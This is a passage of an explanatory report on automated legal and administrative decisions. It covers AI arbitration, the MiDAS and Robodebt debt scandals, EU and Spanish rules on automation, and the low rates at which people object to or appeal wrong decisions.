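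Opponents reply that consent cannot turn every procedure into arbitration. The 1925 act does not clearly define arbitration, but the US Supreme Court has described it as involving a neutral third party, and Congress was certainly not thinking of software. Schmitz considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award. Some of the Québec court's reasons would also apply even if both parties had agreed to the use of AI. The court worried that AI cannot weigh human values when the law allows discretion, and that AI may carry hidden biases.

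The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators likewise advises arbitrators against leaving legal analysis to AI if it could influence their decisions. The AI Arbitrator does such analysis in every case, so the AAA's system seems to depend on the parties' consent even though a human signs the award.

In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with the basic features of arbitration. There would be no such conflict if the Court decided that arbitration requires a human.

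The AAA expects to expand into consumer and employment disputes, where consent may be as doubtful as it was at e-Court. Arbitration Matters warns that parties who agree to let AI decide will have very little room to contest the result.

Parties who want to avoid the question can agree under the AAA's rules that the award will be advisory. This might suit Nadia and the contractor if they hope to work together again. An advisory award would not help a creditor whose debtor refuses to pay, because a court could not enforce it.

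## Michigan and Australia: automated debts that appeals did not stop

A benefits agency can decide by itself that someone owes it money, whereas an arbitrator needs the parties' agreement and a private creditor needs a court. Agencies in Michigan and Australia automated this decision and left it to the people affected to appeal, which is grade 3 delegation. Many people who appealed won, and the agencies dropped or corrected their debts but kept issuing the same kind of faulty debt to others.

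Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt applied fixed rules that people had written, rather than a model that had learned from data. Both wrongly spread a person's income evenly over a period when it had varied.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2013 | Mid-2015 |
| First internal warning | No public record | Late 2014 |
| First successful appeal | No public date | 2016 |
| End of automatic decisions | August 2015 | November 2019 |
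| Who exposed the error | Claimants, state auditors and a member of Congress | Government lawyers, then tribunal members |

### Michigan: silence as evidence of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million. A state report described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

Suppose Carl, a welder in Flint, earned $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter. He then lost his job and drew $350 a week in unemployment benefits for the other seven weeks, truthfully reporting that he had no wages. His employer reported his pay to the state as a single quarterly total of $7,800. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so Carl appears to have hidden $600 in wages every week he claimed benefits.

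Fraud also requires intent, which wage records cannot show. MiDAS put a questionnaire in Carl's online benefits account and gave him ten days to answer. If he did not answer in time, the program would treat the discrepancy as fraud. He would then have to repay $2,450, and the penalty could be four times that sum, for a total of $12,250.

Carl might easily miss the questionnaire. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* reports that messages went to obscure online accounts, often six months or more after the events. The AFL-CIO is a union federation and hardly neutral, but the state's auditors also criticised the notices. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports their finding that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so those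 people could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the agency also needed to explain its accusations better.

MiDAS also examined claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. To defend a claim that old, Carl would have needed payslips from a job he had left years earlier.

### What the 93% error rate covers

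The 93% error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS covers only the cases in which the computer acted alone. The agency made 53,633 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 fully automated ones and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Some of the people in those 20,965 cases may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

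Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 other findings. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human involvement was associated with a much lower error rate, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, almost half of the reviewed findings were wrong, and 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. Involving a person would not have helped Carl if that person accepted the $600 a week as fact.

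The agency could have learned much of this from its own appeals. Open Minds reports that the auditors found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. Appeals are not a random sample of decisions, but the later review of automated findings showed almost the same error rate.

The agency switched off the automatic findings on 7 August 2015. It is unclear why, or whether anyone inside the agency had warned about false accusations before then. In September 2014 the consultants CSG had reported a backlog of older claims that were harder to process, partly because of converted data, but this was not a warning about fraud findings. Outsiders did the most to expose the problem. Claimants sued in 2015, the state's Auditor General published critical audits in 2016, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, requested the inquiry that produced the 93% figure, the Associated Press (2017)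 reported.

Switching off the program did not cancel its earlier accusations. When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled with claimants in February 2017, it was still reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting some 40,000 people, it reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency finished the review that August and was refunding more than $20.8 million, it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If MiDAS had accused Carl in its first month, he could have waited almost four years to clear his name. The employment lawyer David Blanchard told Northern Express that even his clients' families assumed the clients must have done something wrong.

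### Australia: a debt created by division

Australians who work while receiving unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single annual figure.

Suppose Aisha worked in a warehouse for 13 fortnights and earned A$1,600 in each. She was then unemployed for 13 fortnights, reported no income and received A$500 in benefits each time. She earned A$20,800 that year, an average of A$800 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

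| Each fortnight on benefits | Aisha's actual situation | Robodebt's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,550 |

The judge Emilios Kyrou explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) that the department also added a 10% "recovery fee". Aisha would therefore receive a demand for A$5,005 although she owed nothing.

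The average is correct for the year. But Aisha claimed benefits only in the fortnights when she earned nothing, so the program overstated her income in every fortnight she claimed. Although it understated her income while she was working, that did not help her because she was not claiming benefits then.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings. If Ben earned A$800 in all 26 fortnights, claimed benefits in 13 of them and reported no income, he would have received A$4,550 too much. His annual income is the same as Aisha's, so the tax figure alone cannot show which of them owes the money.

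### Who has to prove the debt

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's. Its officers investigated the files that seemed most likely to contain an overpayment, and often contacted both the recipient and the employer. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of the discrepancies led to a debt. Officers did not investigate every discrepancy, so some recipients in the other 93% may also have owed money, but the low figure should have made the department wary of treating a mismatch as a debt.

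Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, the rule that whoever claims a debt must show that it exists. The department sent Aisha an income figure and required her to disprove it. If she did not answer, or if it found her explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed she owed the money. The department had the legal power to get payroll records from employers but no longer used it for this purpose. Aisha would have had to find old payslips or bank statements herself, for income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

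The best argument for this approach is that recipients know what they earned and have a duty to report it. Asking Aisha about a discrepancy was reasonable. But her failure to answer would not have shown what she earned in a given fortnight, and the law based her benefit on that amount.

Jonas, the German debtor, could stop his gym's claim without giving reasons, whereas Aisha had to supply evidence to an agency that was both her creditor and the judge of her explanation.

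### The tribunal rulings

Aisha could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. At its first level, a single member heard the applicant in private, normally without the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the ruling. Between 2016 and 2022, members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to Kyrou.

Carney was the tribunal member in one of these cases, in March 2017. He asked the department to explain the legal basis for averaging and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not answer two of his questions. Carney ruled that the method was unlawful because an average could not prove an overpayment.

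The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. It accepted the result for that applicant but continued to average other people's incomes, and it did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. It treated other defeats the same way. Kyrou reports that the department felt free to continue because some tribunal members had accepted averaging.

The department had good reason to appeal because tribunal members disagreed, and a published decision from the tribunal's second level could have helped settle the question. But it also had a strong financial reason not to. The average debt was A$2,184, according to the Law Society Journal's *Bringing robo-debts before the law*, so giving up 431 debts of that size would have cost less than A$1 million. A public defeat would have put debts worth more than a thousand times as much at risk. In May 2018 an internal recommendation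 advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The people who won had no reason to appeal further. If the tribunal cancelled Aisha's debt, she had everything she had asked for and no way of knowing how many others had received the same ruling. Austaxpolicy describes the only case that had reached the second level at the time of writing. The applicant brought it because he thought his debt was still too high after the first ruling.

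Bundy, who had managed the department's appeals branch, told an inquiry that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is a fair point about routine decisions, but it does not explain why Bundy had not read Carney's ruling or the 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful.

### Five years from warning to stop

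Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, gave that advice before Robodebt began. A briefing in February 2015 told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people over Robodebt. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints against the government. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison.

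Wilson's conduct undermined one of the main outside checks on the scheme. After press criticism, the Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully, a month after Carney had ruled the opposite. The department resumed the programme, which it had paused in January.

A government lawyer and the courts ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer base debts solely on averages. On 27 November, in a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared that her debt had no proper legal basis, which the government had conceded. In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and refund what people had paid.

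By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, presumably because Carney counts the debts differently. The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

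A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was inaccurate and broke the law. It also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. It said the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and creating or expanding a body that could audit such systems.

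### Compensation, for those who registered

The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News.

A first settlement in 2021 paid victims about A$112 million on top of their refunds. After the royal commission uncovered new documents, lawyers for the victims reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, less A$35 million for the company that funded part of the litigation. If Aisha had repaid some of her false debt, she could take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. If she had paid nothing, she could get A$1,000, but only if she showed that the demand had harmed her. She could also ask for an individual assessment, which might bring her much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

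The lawyers expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start the individual ones in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On that schedule, some people will be paid more than a decade after their first letter.

Only people who registered can receive anything from the new settlement. About 125,000 did, far fewer than the 433,000 who had received unlawful demands. Some of the rest may have missed the notice or not wanted to relive the experience. One objector told the court that many victims were vulnerable and unlikely to realise that they had to register, a step the 2021 settlement had not required. The court still approved the new settlement as fair, although it depends on people answering a letter, as the original scheme did.

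### Making one ruling count for everyone

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and it can require an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can send an important case to a senior panel. Other members must normally take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases.

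Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest, but he concedes that an agency could still avoid a ruling by settling the case. Carney is more doubtful. He argues that the reforms have repaired the route for individual complaints but do too little to prevent systemic harm. An agency that loses on a point affecting many people could also be required either to appeal or to stop using the method and correct every other case in which it was used.

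Better software would not have prevented Aisha's false debt. The program divided A$20,800 by 26 correctly, but the annual figure did not show when she had earned the money. A language model given the same figure could not have determined that either. It might have written her a more convincing letter, making the demand harder to question.

AI could make it harder to correct other people's cases after one person wins an appeal. Because Robodebt used the same rule each time, the government could identify the debts based on averages and cancel them together. A language model might misread Aisha's payslip but read the next person's correctly, so the agency would learn little from her appeal about which other decisions were wrong. It would have to review a sample, or perhaps every case.

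AI could also help with the problem Bundy described. A current model could read 13,000 tribunal decisions a year and group those that rejected the same method, and a lawyer could check the result in a few days. This would be useful to an agency that had overlooked a pattern in its defeats, but in Australia the department's lawyers had read enough of the rulings to advise against a public challenge.

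## Where the law allows automated decisions

Robodebt's faulty step, a division by 26, determined who owed money, although it looked like simple arithmetic. A law that lets machines handle only the mechanical parts of a case needs a way to recognise steps like this, and three European laws try to do so with different tests. Under the EU's AI Act, the main test is whether a tool influences the ruling. Under EU data-protection law, it is whether a human really took part in the decision. Under Spain's rules on court technology, it is whether the step requires legal interpretation.

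Suppose a dental clinic in Seville asks a court in March 2026 to order Lucía to pay €1,000, plus interest, for treatment that ended in March 2020. Someone has to check that the clinic paid the court fee, calculate the interest, consider whether the claim was filed too late, and draft the ruling.

### The AI Act: influence on the ruling

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. Courts may still use such systems, but the systems must meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight. The Act's preamble cites the risk of bias, error and opacity as the reason for this classification, and adds that final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity".

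The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a program that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders as an example of a high-risk system. Human review of the output does not change the classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose. The Default Assistant from Los Angeles would therefore almost certainly be high-risk in Europe, although it leaves every decision to a person. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

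Purely ancillary administration is not high-risk. The draft's examples include transcribing hearings, checking that a party has paid the court fee and searching for delivery addresses. The Commission reasons that such tasks do not affect how a court decides an individual case. This is questionable for address searches, because if the software finds an old address for the defendant, they may never learn of the claim and will probably lose by default.

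Article 6(3) also exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk, on the ground that they do not materially influence the outcome. A tool qualifies if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or spotting incomplete forms;
- does preparatory work, such as indexing and searching;
- improves work that a human has already finished, for example by correcting the style of a judgment;
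- compares finished human decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies, without replacing them unless a human properly reviews the case.

A system that profiles people, for instance by using personal data to predict whether they are reliable, can never use the exemption.

Providers assess their own products, so they have an interest in calling them preparatory. The European Commission tries to limit this. A tool can be preparatory if it gives a judge general information about the law, but not if it recommends a result in the case. Providers also cannot avoid the rule by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. A program that files Lucía's case under "contract law" would be exempt. It would lose the exemption if it also recommended whether the court should admit the claim, even if court staff reviewed the recommendation later.

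The rule covers the court's tools but not those of the parties, so a debt buyer could use AI to prepare 10,000 claims without meeting these duties, while the court's program for checking those claims would have to meet every one. Software that follows fixed rules may also fall outside the Act. In a footnote about voting-advice websites, the Commission says that purely rule-based matching does not count as AI. By the same logic, the Act would not cover Germany's payment-order software, which issues enforceable orders that usually no human has read. Yet a language model that only suggested a decision to a judge would be high-risk.

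The Act treats arbitration and other out-of-court procedures in the same way if the outcome binds at least one side. The AAA's AI Arbitrator would be high-risk if the association offered it in the EU, though probably not for awards that are only advisory. *Clashing Frameworks*, an article on the Act and arbitration, proposes exempting commercial arbitration fully or partly, because the duties fit badly with confidentiality and the parties' freedom to design their own procedure. An exemption is reasonable for two companies with lawyers, but it would be a poor idea for a body like e-Court, where many debtors were treated as having chosen arbitration only because they did not answer.

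None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The stated reason, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, was that the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems were not ready. High-risk systems already on the market by then have longer to comply. Modulos, which sells AI-governance software, says public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly. A court that installed a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

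### Article 22: who really decided?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The article covers ordinary software as well as AI.

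The SCHUFA case was the European Court of Justice's (CJEU) first opportunity to interpret this article, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who could not get a loan because of SCHUFA's information asked how it had scored her. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

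In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if the score counted only as a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it because SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the bank would be unable to explain it because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

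The case concerned a company that sells scores to lenders, so it does not directly settle what happens when a court relies on its own software. But the reasoning fits that situation too. Suppose a program gives the claim against Lucía 92 points out of 100, and the judge signs an order for every claim above 80. The score would then determine the result, as SCHUFA's did, even though a judge signed the order.

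The Court did not say how often someone must follow a score before the score becomes the decision, and the rate of agreement is an imperfect measure of whether the person is checking the results. If a program calculates 1,000 fees correctly, a clerk who checks them all and a clerk who checks none will both agree with it every time. To tell them apart, a supervisor would have to insert a few wrong results and see who noticed.

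Article 22 probably permits Germany's automated payment orders, if it covers them at all. The regulation's preamble describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, and an order to pay a gym bill arguably doesn't do that. German law authorises machine processing of these orders. The CJEU requires such laws to let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, and an objection seems to provide all three. Under the European rulings on payment orders, that isn't enough for consumer contracts, because some checks must happen whether or not the debtor objects.

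### Spain: automated, proactive and assisted actions

Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 includes rules written specifically for the courts' computer systems. The text in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023), defines three kinds of action:

- In an automated action, a suitably programmed system acts without a human taking part in the individual case. This is allowed for procedural steps and simple decisions that require no legal interpretation. Examples are numbering pages, archiving a case and declaring a decision final.
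- A proactive action is an automated action that the system starts by itself. It reuses information from one file to send an alert or produce a direct effect for another purpose, in the same file or a different one.
- In an assisted action, the system drafts all or part of a complex document that may support a ruling. It may do so only when the user wants a draft, and the user must be able to change all of it. The draft has no force until a judge, prosecutor or senior court official validates the final text and takes responsibility for it.

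Courts must be able to identify, trace and justify every automated or proactive action, perform it without automation, and reverse it afterwards. The requirement that actions be reversible would have helped in Michigan, where switching off MiDAS left its earlier accusations in place. All three kinds of action also require public, objective criteria and a record of the decisions. The law allows an official technical committee to audit the system and its source code but does not require it to.

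*Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* (Julià-Pijoan, 2026) traces the ban on automating legal interpretation to Article 117 of the Spanish constitution, which reserves judging to judges. It argues that "automated" covers only software with fixed rules, not AI, and that a step is suitable for automation only if the law spells out every criterion and a programmer can code them all. Robodebt would have failed this test, because no law required the department to average people's incomes.

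Julià-Pijoan also criticises the law's limits as too vague, and one of the law's own examples, declaring a decision final, supports this. A computer can count the days since delivery, but if the court sent the papers to Lucía's old flat, the period may never have begun, and whether it did is a legal question. The justice ministry is also working on automating the handling of payment orders. It will have to let a judge examine consumer contracts, which certainly requires interpretation.

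A separate set of rules, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), governs judges' own use of AI. According to a summary in Universidad de los Andes' *Instruction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, judges must keep effective control, may use only systems that the authorities provide, and risk disciplinary action if they break the rules.

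### Four tasks in one case

The table applies the three laws to the claim against Lucía. The entries for fees under the AI Act and for drafting under both the AI Act and the Spanish law are based on official examples or explicit rules. The other entries are inferences.

| Task | AI Act | Article 22 | Spanish law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the fee | Not high-risk | Usually no significant effect on a person | Automated |
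| Calculating interest | A fixed formula is probably not AI; high-risk if AI chooses the rate or dates | Covered if it settles what she owes without real human involvement | Automated once the rate and dates are settled |
| Flagging a late claim | Listing dates is not high-risk; recommending a result is | The flag may be the decision if judges nearly always follow it | No clear category |
| Drafting the ruling | High-risk, no exemption | Allowed if a human really decides | Assisted; a judge must validate it |

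The laws are largely consistent about the fee and the ruling. Interest is harder because someone has to choose the date it runs from, though a program can do the calculation perfectly once that date is set. Suppose the rate is 8% a year and the clinic claims six years' simple interest, or €480. If interest runs only from the clinic's first written demand, in March 2024, Lucía owes €160 in interest.

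The same letter could decide whether Lucía owes anything. Suppose claims like this expire after five years unless the creditor sends a written demand, which restarts the period. The clinic sued after six years, so its case depends on the letter. Under the draft guidelines, a program that only arranges the events in a file into a timeline is not high-risk. But if the timeline lists "March 2024: demand sent" and omits that there is no proof she received it, the judge may well conclude that the clinic sued in time. That could cost Lucía at least €1,000, even though the program recommended nothing.

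As with the Default Assistant, a missing flag is harder to catch than a mistaken one. It can also do more harm, because Lucía can lose the case over it, while a mistaken flag wastes a few minutes of the judge's time. None of the three laws distinguishes between missing and mistaken flags. Spain's categories hardly fit flags, because a flag is not a draft document and an automatic alert is not allowed to involve legal interpretation.

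The laws require a human for the ruling itself but do not specify how much that person must read. The e-Court arbitrator who reportedly signed awards without looking at them would have met a simple requirement that a human validate the text. Article 22, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA, comes closest to addressing this, because its application depends on whether the machine produced the result in practice.

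### Is there a right to a human decision?

Supporters of a right to a human decision argue that a person can respond to circumstances that the program's designers didn't foresee, such as Leila's stay in hospital. A judge can also exercise discretion and take responsibility for the result. Losing to a machine may feel like not having been heard, even if the answer is right. In 2025, the EU adopted a limited version of this right for out-of-court consumer disputes. Parties must be told when a body uses automated means in its decisions, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome, according to the European Commission.

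In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a human rather than a machine make a decision. Huq examines several justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part in the process and receiving reasons, and finds that none of them justifies a general right. Human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain. Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which roughly means a decision by a system that meets proper standards of accuracy, fairness and privacy.

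The evidence from Los Angeles partly supports Huq's position, because court staff missed serious defects and the Default Assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students. A hurried human may protect Lucía less than a good program would.

But a good average does not help someone whose own case went wrong. If a program is right in 97 of 100 cases and a clerk in 94, Lucía should prefer the program before her case is decided. If hers is then one of the three cases the program gets wrong, she needs someone to look at her file. Huq's standard also requires courts to know how often a system is wrong. Without that figure, nobody can say whether Germany's payment orders meet the standard.

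*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests a way to obtain this evidence for AI used by US government agencies. Agencies would document how they test and monitor each system, and courts would defer to those that had audited their systems against set standards. Some model updates would also require a new legal procedure, which is sensible because an update can change who wins.

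A right to human review does little for people who stay silent if they must request it. Under the consumer-dispute rules, someone like Daan, who never answered e-Court, would get no review. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions even if no one complains, but national law can lift the prohibition if it lets people ask for human review. If Lucía never opens the letter, no human will review her case under either rule.

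## How much error objections and appeals catch

Most of the systems described so far rely on the person facing the order to report a mistake. How well this works depends on the detection rate, which here means the share of wrong decisions that these people report. No court seems to have measured this rate, but courts do count how many people respond, object or appeal, and the numbers are mostly low.

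### How many people respond

Only about 5.5% of defendants in California debt cases file an answer, the document that disputes the claim, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Paperwork Prevents Consumers From Participating in Lawsuits* (2026). For *One-Sided Litigation* (2023), Johnson Raba studied 2.2 million California court records from 2009 to 2020 and found that consumers took part in fewer than 10% of cases. People defend themselves somewhat more often in England and Wales, where the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) lists 388,000 money claims and 45,000 defences for the last quarter of 2025. German courts completed about 321,000 cases in 2019 that had begun as payment orders, equal to 7% of that year's payment-order procedures (Ekert, Meller-Hannich and colleagues, *Erforschung der Ursachen des Rückgangs der Eingangszahlen bei den Zivilgerichten*,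 2023).

The European payment order allows a fairer comparison because debtors in every country get the same form and 30 days to object. The European Commission's *On the application of Regulation (EC) 1896/2006* (2015) reports that 4% of defendants objected in Austria and around 16% in Germany and France. *Commission report European order for payment* (2015) reports that more than half objected in Greece, and that objections are generally rarer where creditors use the procedure often.

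| Procedure | What people did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Debt suits, Los Angeles | Responded | 6% |
| Money claims, England and Wales | Defended the claim | 12% |
| Domestic payment orders, Germany | Objected, and the case went to court | 7% |
| European payment orders, Austria | Objected | 4% |
| European payment orders, Germany and France | Objected | 16% |
| European payment orders, Greece | Objected | Over 50% |
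| Final small-claims decisions, British Columbia | Applied for judicial review | Under 2% |

Austrians and Greeks had the same right to object, so the form cannot explain the gap between their objection rates. The kinds of claims and creditors probably differ. The rates don't show that nearly all Austrian claims are correct or that half the Greek ones are wrong. The German rate of 16% is still useful because it is the closest figure to an objection rate for Germany's domestic orders, although people may dispute cross-border debts more often.

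### What a 6% response rate can hide

Suppose a court receives 30,000 debt claims a year, 4% of the claims are unjustified, and 6% of defendants answer. These are round numbers based on Los Angeles. The court then has 1,200 unjustified claims and 1,800 answers. The number of unjustified claims that answers can catch depends on how many of the 1,800 come from the 1,200 people who don't owe the money.

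| How often wronged defendants answer | Bad claims contested | Bad claims unopposed |
|---|---|---|
| As often as everyone else (6%) | 72 | 1,128 |
| Five times the average rate (30%) | 360 | 840 |
| Always | 1,200 | 0 |

A 6% response rate is compatible with every row. The court would have to audit both answered and unanswered claims to find out which row is closest to the truth. If it found that 4% of the 28,200 unanswered claims and 20% of the 1,800 answered ones were bad, there would be 1,128 bad unanswered claims and 360 bad answered ones, for a detection rate of 24%. Worledge and colleagues audited only cases that ended in default, so Los Angeles still needs the figure for answered claims.

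Defendants who contest a claim can still lose. Holland's *Junk Justice* analysed 4,400 lawsuits by debt buyers, in which 98% of consumers had no lawyer. Those who gave notice that they would defend themselves did poorly, both in court and in settlements. Some presumably owed the money. But if a third of the 360 wronged defendants in the audit example lost or gave in anyway, the court would correct only 240 of the 1,488 bad claims.

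### Why people do not respond

The most obvious obstacle to filing an answer is the fee, which is at least $225 in California. There is also no single form for an answer. Defendants who can't afford the fee must fill in a separate form to have it waived, and may have to list their income, expenses, bank accounts and the value of their car. If Elena, the Los Angeles defendant, thinks she owes $2,200 rather than the $2,400 claimed, she would have to pay at least $225 to dispute $200.

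Answering also takes planning. Greiner, Jimenez and Lupica suggest in *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers* that people in financial trouble may struggle to set a goal, make a plan and stick to it, especially if they have to rearrange their work and find transport to the court. Their letters also ask readers to remember a time when they were kind before raising harder tasks, such as phoning a debt collector, presumably because shame or dread keeps some people from starting at all. These hypotheses about why people stay silent don't show how many do so for each reason.

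Debtors also often lack adequate information about the debt, the judgment and how creditors enforce it, Cohen and Bar-Gill write in *How to Communicate the Nudge*. But putting more information in the creditor's papers doesn't seem to help much. The Debt Collection Lab found that defendants were no more likely to respond after California made debt buyers document their claims, and the average response rate was still only 8%. Better documentation doesn't help people who never received the lawsuit or can't pay the fee.

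### Clearer letters and easier replies

A letter from someone other than the creditor can work better. In a randomised trial with defendants in debt cases at the Boston Municipal Court, Greiner and Matthews (2015, *The Problem of Default, Part I*) found that two kinds of mailing each roughly doubled the share of defendants who took part in their case, compared with a control group that received neither. Neither mailing worked better than the other. In Texas, where 62% of debt-claim judgments were defaults, Texas Appleseed (2023) developed a plain-language packet for courts to send out. Its own study suggests the packet would make people more likely to respond.

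If such a letter doubled the response rate in the 30,000-claim example, wronged defendants might contest 144 bad claims instead of 72, or 720 instead of 360. At $1 each, the letters would cost $30,000, which is very cheap for the errors they could expose. The gain would be smaller if the letter mainly drew replies from people who owe the money and want to pay in instalments. Even if defendants contested 720 bad claims, another 480 would remain unopposed.

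Courts could also stop requiring defendants to file a written answer. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that only four states let defendants in all debt cases appear in court without filing one. The consultancy January Advisors modeled data from Minnesota and Marion County, Indiana, and estimated that between 5,000 and 12,400 more Californians would come to court if they didn't have to file an answer. Creditors might benefit too, because they recover less of the original debt after a default judgment than after other judgments.

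Getting more people to court doesn't necessarily reduce wrong results. Pew Charitable Trusts examined 400 cases in Missouri and Connecticut that ended in an agreement, and found that 46% of defendants in Missouri and 43% in Connecticut had negotiated a lower principal. Pew also warns that people without advice may agree to pay debts they don't owe. The Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* reports that in some places these agreements are almost as common as default judgments, and that many people who sign them may not know what they will cost. Elena could take part in her case and still agree to pay $1,700 of the $2,400 when she owes nothing.

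### Why a low reversal rate proves little

A low success rate for appeals is unreliable evidence that decisions are sound, though courts and agencies sometimes cite it. An example with two hypothetical courts shows why.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 50 | 200 |
| Successful appeals, all justified | 40 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 10% |
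| Detection rate | 40% | 2% |

Court B has the lower reversal rate but makes ten times as many mistakes. Perhaps most of the people it wronged never heard about the decision, while most of those who appealed owed the money and wanted more time. A low number of appeals is no better as evidence of accuracy, since a court can reduce appeals by charging a high fee.

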